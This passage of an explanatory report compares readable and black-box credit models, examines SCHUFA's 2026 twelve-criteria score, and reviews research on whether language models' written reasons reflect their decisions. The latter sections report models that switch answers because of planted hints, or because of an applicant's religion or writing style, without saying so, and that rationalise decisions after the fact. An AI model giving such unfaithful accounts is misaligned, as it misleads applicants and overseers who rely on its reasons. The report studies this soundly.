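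Lending data have given similar results. In 2018 the credit scoring company FICO ran a competition to explain black-box models of home loans, and Rudin's team entered a readable model instead. Rudin and Radin report in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019) that deep networks and simpler methods differed in accuracy by less than 1% on these data, which was within the margin of error. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability.

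Large pretrained models for tables have since raised the standard. TabPFN, which Hollmann, Müller and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, learned from millions of artificial datasets. It takes a whole table of past cases as input and predicts new ones without further training. With both methods on default settings, TabPFN scored an average of 0.939 on datasets with up to 10,000 rows, compared with 0.752 for CatBoost, a leading method based on decision trees.

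Those figures make the gap look larger than it is because they are normalised, so that on each dataset the best method gets 1 and the worst gets 0. If the worst has an AUC of 0.84 and the best 0.86, a score of 0.939 means an AUC of about 0.859, and 0.752 means about 0.855. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) reports that a later version beat XGBoost, another tree method, on every small and medium-sized classification dataset, again with default settings, but a win counts the same whatever the margin.

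A small margin can still be worth a lot of money to a bank. The 1.25% gain in *Your Spending Needs Attention* is good evidence that lenders lose something by refusing to use deep networks, but it doesn't show how far behind a well-made additive model would have been. The network also learned from customers' transactions, and German law now bars account payments from credit scores.

Anyone who wants to use a black box on tables of meaningful features should have to justify it. Rudin suggested a rule that would help, requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives were. This would add little work, since a competent team should be making that comparison anyway.

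### Why photographs and text are harder

An additive model of a photograph would need a curve for every pixel value. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, and none means anything alone. If a husky in the photograph moves slightly to the left, many of these values change while the right answer stays the same. Text poses a similar difficulty, because "good" means something different after "not".

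Researchers have tried to make at least the last step readable. In *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019), a network compares patches of a new photograph with patches from its training photographs, then adds up weighted similarity scores. A reader can see that the network identified a bird because its head resembled the head in one training photograph and its wing resembled the wing in another. On photographs of 200 bird species, this design lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points. But a deep network still determines which patches count as similar, and Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that its similarity scores can differ from a person's judgment.

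Leonelli thinks Rudin's advice is out of date for text, because nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree. The paper proposes dividing the work. In its example, a language model reads the documents in a welfare claim and proposes values for facts such as income and residency. A Bayesian network, a diagram of facts linked by stated probabilities, then works out whether the claimant is eligible. If the values contradict each other, the system has the language model reread the documents. A claimant who is turned down could dispute a particular link in the diagram.

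This is only a design, and Leonelli lists unsolved problems, including how to translate ordinary language into the diagram's fixed categories. The consistency check could also miss plausible mistakes, such as the language model reading an income of €3,000 as €2,000. The diagram's rules might then be applied correctly to the wrong figure. But the claimant could see the figure and correct it, which she couldn't do with a list of highlighted words.

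### SCHUFA's twelve criteria

Credit scoring uses tabular data, so it should suit readable models, and Germany is now trying one on a national scale. On 17 March 2026 SCHUFA, whose scores the Court of Justice had treated as automated decisions in 2023, introduced a score with twelve published criteria. Huertas, in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, says the previous method used about 250 data points. SCHUFA calculates the new score, which runs from 100 to 999, by adding up the points for each criterion. It says people can do this sum themselves without any knowledge of statistics.

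SCHUFA gives 264 points for a clean payment record. Someone who has just settled an overdue debt gets 100, which rises to 152 after two years. Huertas reports that SCHUFA calculates no score while a debt is unresolved. People who haven't applied for a current account or credit card in the past year get another 117 points. Enquiries from outside banking, such as those from online shops, count separately, and SCHUFA awards the full 99 points for one or none.

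Here is how two people who have always paid on time would do on half of the criteria:

| Criterion | Tenant | Homeowner |
|---|---|---|
| Payment record | No problems: 264 | No problems: 264 |
| Applications for accounts and cards | None: 117 | None: 117 |
| Enquiries from outside banking | One: 99 | One: 99 |
| Time at current address | Three months: 0 | 20 years: 94 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | Four years: 23 | 20 years: 69 |
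| Mortgage | No: 0 | Yes: 55 |
| **Total** | **503** | **698** |

The tenant can find out by subtraction why he is 195 points behind, and LIME and SHAP would add nothing to the explanation. He loses 94 points for having moved, 46 for his newer bank contract and 55 for not having a mortgage. He can also see that paying his bills even more punctually wouldn't gain him any points.

Reading the points also reveals oddities. SCHUFA gives 18 points to someone with no bank contract, because a person without an account can't overdraw it. Someone who opens a first account drops to 0 on this criterion and has only 12 points after a year. Whether or not people find the reason convincing, they can see the rule and argue about it.

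### Does the new score predict as well?

Under Rudin's rule, a company would publish the accuracy of the readable model even if it used the black box. SCHUFA has published a readable model, but Huertas gives no figure for its accuracy. He reports only the company's assurance that accuracy remains high and that customers' tests confirmed this. Huertas warns that cutting the data points from about 250 to twelve may reduce the score's predictive power, and that lenders may need extra data or models of their own.

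According to SCHUFA, the change leaves 83% of people in the same score class, moves 9% up and moves 8% down. These figures measure agreement with the old method, not accuracy, since the two methods could agree and both be wrong. If the percentages hold for all 68 million people in SCHUFA's files, about 5.4 million moved down without doing anything differently.

The reform is also a weaker test of Rudin's argument than it appears, because it isn't clear how complex the old scores were. Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg, a consumer advice centre, points out that hardly anyone knows exactly how credit scores are calculated. If the old scores were also simple sums, they were opaque more because they were secret than because they were complex, and SCHUFA only replaced one sum with a shorter one. The reform doesn't show what would happen if a lender gave up a deep network.

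When SCHUFA last gave figures, about 25% of the companies that used its older industry scores were using the new one, including eight of its 100 largest score customers. It expected about 50%, including 25 of the 100 largest, by the end of 2026. Banks generally need their supervisor's approval to switch, so the old scores remain available until the end of 2028. Until then, a company may still refuse an applicant because of an old score she can't calculate, even if she has added up her twelve numbers correctly.

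Some of the other scores will outlast the transition. *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026) summarises an investigation by the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, which found that SCHUFA has offered lenders a separate mortgage score since the summer of 2025. Lenders request it about 300 times a week. Some large customers can get additional data drawn from 40 criteria. SCHUFA replied that it had never promised to offer only one score.

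IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026), a comment in the trade press, accepts that banks need several models, since a €500,000 mortgage carries different risks from a €5,000 loan, but objects that customers can't see the other models. That objection seems right, and nothing about a mortgage prevents SCHUFA from publishing a second scorecard. *Schufa* (Schaaf, 2026) notes that since 20 November the company has had to disclose what influences its score most. The new section 37a isn't limited to the twelve-criteria score, so mortgage applicants should benefit too.

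### "What does my flat have to do with my finances?"

A man in Hesse put this question to his local consumer advice centre in April, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations. vzbv analysed complaints that people brought to advice centres between March and May. Some people had dropped a class or more although their finances hadn't changed. One had more than €300,000 available, no debts and a score of 695. Others asked SCHUFA for reasons and got only general information or no answer.

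The analysis is qualitative. Advice centres write up cases they find unusual, and vzbv says these can't show how common the problems are. People who understood their scores had no reason to complain. The period also began in the month of the launch, when many people were comparing their new score with the old one. They could recalculate the new score but not the old one, so nobody outside SCHUFA could explain the difference. Complaints of this kind should become rarer as people get used to the new scale.

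The objections to the criteria themselves are likely to last. People complained that they lost points for moving house, switching to a cheaper provider, or never having needed a credit card. Some felt they had to plan their contracts around the score, which is bad for them and may eventually make the score less accurate. If people keep old credit cards only for the points, the age of a card will be a weaker sign of how they handle money.

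A 22-year-old from Saxony said the score treated ordinary facts about being young as risks. Anyone can check this against the published points. If his first bank contract dates from his eighteenth birthday, he can get at most 23 of the 69 points for that criterion. SCHUFA awards the full 81 points for credit cards only once the oldest card is 15 years old. German law now forbids using age in such scores, but these criteria partly act as proxies for it. A consumer advice centre quoted in Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Ist der neue Schufa-Score ungerecht gegenüber Jüngeren?* thinks the complaint that young people lose out is only partly true, and regional banks say they also consider other factors.

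SCHUFA gives reasons for its criteria, and some are better than others. The age of a bank contract reflects the person's conduct, because someone who has kept their agreements for ten years has shown that they can. For mortgages, SCHUFA points out that a bank has already examined the borrower in unusual detail. The reason for the address criterion is weaker. SCHUFA says that people who have recently moved are statistically more likely to get into payment difficulties.

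Suppose that is true, and 3 in 100 recent movers default, compared with 2 in 100 otherwise similar people who didn't move. The criterion would then be statistically relevant, as the law requires. But 97 of the 100 movers would lose points even though they repay, including some who moved for a better job. The man in Hesse can see how many points his flat is worth. To decide whether SCHUFA is right to count it, he would also need the default rates, some idea of why movers default more often, and an argument that it's fair to judge him by what other movers do.

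## Can a language model explain its own decision?

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, would need only seconds to write the man in Hesse an argument for counting his flat. A bank that uses such a model to assess loan applications gets a page of fluent reasons with each decision, whereas LIME and SHAP supply only numbers. But those reasons may have little to do with how the model reached the decision.

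### Reasons before, reasons after, and the computation

Suppose the bank gives a language model the applicant's file and asks whether to lend. The model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the network does a new calculation on the file and everything it has written so far. Many recent models first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, which might compare the applicant's debts with her income. The model then gives its decision, "refuse", and perhaps a paragraph explaining it to her.

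The reasoning a model writes before its decision can affect that decision, because the network takes it as input when it produces the word "refuse", but an explanation written afterwards can't have affected it. The computation that produces the decision is separate from both texts and may use facts that the model never writes down.

Even when the reasoning a model writes out is correct, it may not have affected the answer. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) illustrates this with the question of whether the product of the two smallest primes is greater than their sum. A model could correctly write that 6 is greater than 5 and answer yes, even though it would have answered yes to any question about primes.

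### Planting a hint

Researchers usually test a model's stated reasons by adding a cue that changes its answer and checking whether the reasons mention the cue. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. They added cues such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert, and found that the cues swayed models' answers but never appeared in their chains of thought.

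In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought before answering. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a bank can't assume that a longer explanation is more complete. When further training led models to exploit hints more often, they still acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

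Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switched to the answer in the hint.
4. Have another language model judge whether the chain of thought acknowledges relying on the hint.

The result is a disclosure rate:

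disclosure rate = switched answers that acknowledge the hint / all switched answers

The models switched 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models weren't consistently better. It also depended on the hint:

| What the hint told the model | Switched answers | Disclosure rate |
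|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The models' explanations were least likely to acknowledge the influence of the first two hints, which apply social pressure. A loan file can contain a similar hint, such as a note that another bank has already refused the applicant.

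DeepSeek-R1 had a disclosure rate of 74.8% in this test, almost twice what Chen and colleagues found. The increase doesn't show that the model had become more open. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and the developer may have updated the model.

The measured rate depends heavily on the choice of judge. Young tried a second method, which counted any chain of thought containing certain telltale phrases and sent the rest to a panel of three language models. The overall rate was then 82.6%, and the rate for the professor hint was 97.3%, compared with 53.9% with the first method. The professor rates probably differ because many chains of thought mention the professor but then argue for the answer as if on its merits. Young compared the two methods but had nobody check them by hand.

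Some switches may also be accidents, since small changes to a prompt can change a model's answer. When Young moved the wrong answer to first place without adding any text, 186 answers switched to it. If 186 of the 650 switches in the first row were accidents, the disclosure rate for the others would be about 50%, which is higher than 35.5% but still poor.

### What reaches the applicant

The applicant would normally see only the final text. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the chains of thought and the final answers separately for words related to the hint:

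| Where the hint appears | Share of 10,506 cases |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| Both | 32.4% |
| Neither | 11.8% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B is an extreme case. It referred to the hint in 93% of its chains of thought but in none of its 819 final answers.

Short replies may leave out the hint because the prompt told the models to select one answer and didn't ask them to justify it, even though the omission looks like concealment. The word search is also crude, because words such as "source" and "evaluation" can appear for other reasons. Still, a bank that kept only the final letter would often throw away the more revealing text.

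Future models may write out less of their reasoning, in which case their chains of thought will reveal less about their decisions, even if everything in them is true. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model would use recurrent depth, a technique that lets it work outside the usual sequential thinking.

### Unmentioned reasons in loan decisions

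The hint tests may make models look worse than they would in ordinary use, since real loan files don't contain answer keys. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models without hints. It asked them separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, and measured how often they answered yes to both, or no to both, with a plausible argument each time. The rate reached 13% for some models but was only 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its chain of thought switched on. These low rates don't contradict the results of Chen and colleagues, who looked only at answers that a hint had influenced.

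A test on loan applications is more relevant to the bank. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had a language model suggest facts that might sway a decision and write two versions of each application that differed in one such fact. They gave the pairs to seven models and looked for facts that changed decisions significantly but that the models seldom gave as a reason, with a cut-off of 30% of the pairs in which the decision changed.

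In one pair of loan applications, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one version and approved the other. When explaining the refusal, it treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as too serious to overlook, but when explaining the approval, it treated the same ratio as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness. It didn't mention religion in either explanation. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a net difference of about 93 loans. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

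Five of the seven models favoured women in the loan task but usually did not mention gender. Two versions of Google's Gemma approved formally written applications 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often, so an applicant could be refused a loan because of her writing style and be told in a letter that her debts were the reason.

These effects are small, the loan applications were artificial, and the seven models are no longer the newest. Arcuschin and colleagues also warn that an edit can change more than the intended fact, which could affect even the direction of a bias. But the comparison exposes a problem that nobody could find by reading one letter, because the debt ratio in the letter is real and a lender might reasonably worry about it, even though something else changed the decision.

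### Do some groups get worse explanations?

A bank could treat two groups equally in its decisions and still give one of them less useful explanations. For *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) wrote 80 pairs of prompts about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgments. The people described in each pair differed only in a demographic cue, usually a name. Each prompt stated the decision, and five models had to justify it, producing 400 pairs of explanations.

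Veldanda measured such things as length, tone, hedging and the number of distinct reasons, and reports significant disparities on all eight measures. However, the main test used the absolute difference within each pair:

disparity = |measure for person A − measure for person B|

The disparity can't be negative, so it is above zero whenever the two explanations differ at all. If one has 100 words and the other 113, the disparity is 13 whichever person got the longer one. Explanations for two white men with different names might differ by the same amount, but the study has no such comparison. Its main result therefore shows that explanations vary when the prompt changes slightly, but not that the model treats groups differently.

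The signed differences, which show who got more, are better evidence. On average, explanations for women were 17.3 words longer and gave 1.25 more reasons than those for men. Explanations for Muslims gave 1.55 fewer reasons than those for Christians, but this result rests on only eight pairs of prompts. Neither length nor number of reasons differed significantly by race or age. Four of the 25 signed comparisons that Veldanda reports were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about one.

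Veldanda also told the two models with the largest disparities to ignore personal characteristics, or to explain every decision in equal detail. Neither instruction significantly reduced the differences in length or tone. Veldanda suggests that training built these inequalities into the models. But the instructions would also have failed if the differences were ordinary variation in wording, because such variation has nothing to do with fairness.

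Unequal explanations would matter because an applicant who gets fewer reasons has fewer to dispute. To find out whether unequal explanations are common, researchers need to compare swaps between groups with swaps within a group, and have people judge whether the explanations are equally useful. Veldanda used only automated measures.

### Tracing one output through the network

Researchers can also look inside the network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by their employer, Anthropic, produced single outputs. The network's units are hard to interpret because each responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for part of each layer, built from 30 million "features". A feature here is a pattern of activity inside the network, not an input as in the rest of this report.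 Only a few features are active at once, and many correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas.

To trace an output, the researchers:

1. ran the prompt through the original model and recorded its attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens
2. ran the substitute with the same attention patterns, adding an error term wherever it differed from the original
3. calculated how much each active internal feature contributed to later ones and to the output
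4. removed the weak connections and grouped related features together
5. suppressed some of the groups in the original model to see whether its output changed as the trace predicted

For step 3, the direct contribution of one internal feature to another is

contribution = activity of the first feature × strength of the connection

If a feature has an activity of 2 and a connection of strength 0.3 to another feature, it adds 0.6 to that feature's input. The finished diagram, called an attribution graph, shows these contributions for one token of output.

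In one case, the prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a headache, nausea and high blood pressure, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model answered "visual disturbances". The prompt never named preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but the model's internal features for it were active, and the pregnancy and the blood pressure contributed most to them. Suppressing these features made the model suggest checking for decreased appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct problem. The model's written rationale had also named preeclampsia, so its stated reason matched the internal features.

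In a simpler case, the stated explanation was wrong. The model correctly added 36 and 59, then explained that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. The trace instead showed one path estimating that the sum was near 92 and another working out that it ended in 5, which together gave 95. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to add and to describe addition through different processes, and nothing in its training forced the two to agree.

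In the third case, the model wrote its reasons before its answer. It had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, and multiply it by 5. The user suggested that the final answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the trace showed that it had got this figure by dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's working changed to fit. If a manager's note recommended refusing a loan, a model assessing the application could likewise start from the refusal and look for a reason to support it.

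### What the tracing leaves out

These examples are successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of the mechanism. The method takes attention patterns as given, so it couldn't show why the model used the suggested answer at all in the cosine problem.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a substitute model with error corrections can match the original model exactly on a given prompt. But researchers can't interpret the corrections, so an exact match doesn't mean they understand the computation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that, in a related method, removing the error terms severely disrupts the model.

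The replacement score is one way to measure the gap. It is the share of the prompt's influence on the output that flows only through readable internal features. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compared four designs on 100 prompts, and the best scored 0.617. In that design, about 38% of the influence passed through at least one error term. The same design scored 0.902 on completeness, a more lenient measure that gives partial credit.

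Tracing is also too slow to use for every applicant. Lindsey and colleagues say that an expert usually needs one or two hours to understand the graph for a single token. A bank could trace the word "refuse" in a few disputed cases, but an unremarkable graph would be weak evidence that the decision was sound, because the researchers warn that their method could easily miss an important part of the computation.

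### Could the bank send the applicant the model's reasons?

A written rationale has advantages for her. It can refer to her own circumstances, avoid technical language and connect the facts to the bank's lending rules, which is close to the justification Górski wants. She can also dispute its claims about her, such as the size of her debts, whether or not it describes the computation correctly.

Defenders can add that loan officers don't have perfect insight into their own decisions either, and that developers can train models to disclose more. *CRoS* (2026) presents a training method that rewards a closer link between the reasoning and the answer. In one of its examples, the model worked out the correct answer, acknowledged that the question's metadata suggested another, and gave that one instead. Anyone who read the reasoning could see why the final answer was wrong.

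A language model can justify almost anything. Veldanda also asked each model to defend the opposite decision about the same person, and the models did so in all but four cases, which were technical failures. A bank could get an equally polished letter for a refusal decided by coin toss. Laws that require reasons require the ones behind the actual decision. A persuasive letter may also discourage an applicant from appealing, since people can take an explanation as a sign of competence.

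The omissions are worse for her than the errors. She can check a false statement about her debts, but she can't object to the influence of her religion or writing style if the letter never mentions it.

The bank shouldn't send an applicant the model's reasons unchecked, but it could treat them as a draft and test them. Suppose the draft gives her debts as the reason for the refusal. The bank lowers the debts sharply and runs the application ten times, since a language model's answers can vary. The model still refuses nine times, so her debts were probably not the main reason. The bank then restores her real debts and rewrites her informal cover letter in formal English, and the model approves eight times out of ten. Her informal writing is a reason that the draft left out and that the bank would struggle to defend.

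This kind of testing can reveal only the effects of inputs that somebody thinks to change. Explanations are easier to check if the language model never makes the decision, as in Leonelli's design, where it only extracts facts from the documents and a readable model applies the rules. The language model could then turn the result into a letter, and a loan officer could check every sentence against the facts and the rules before signing it.
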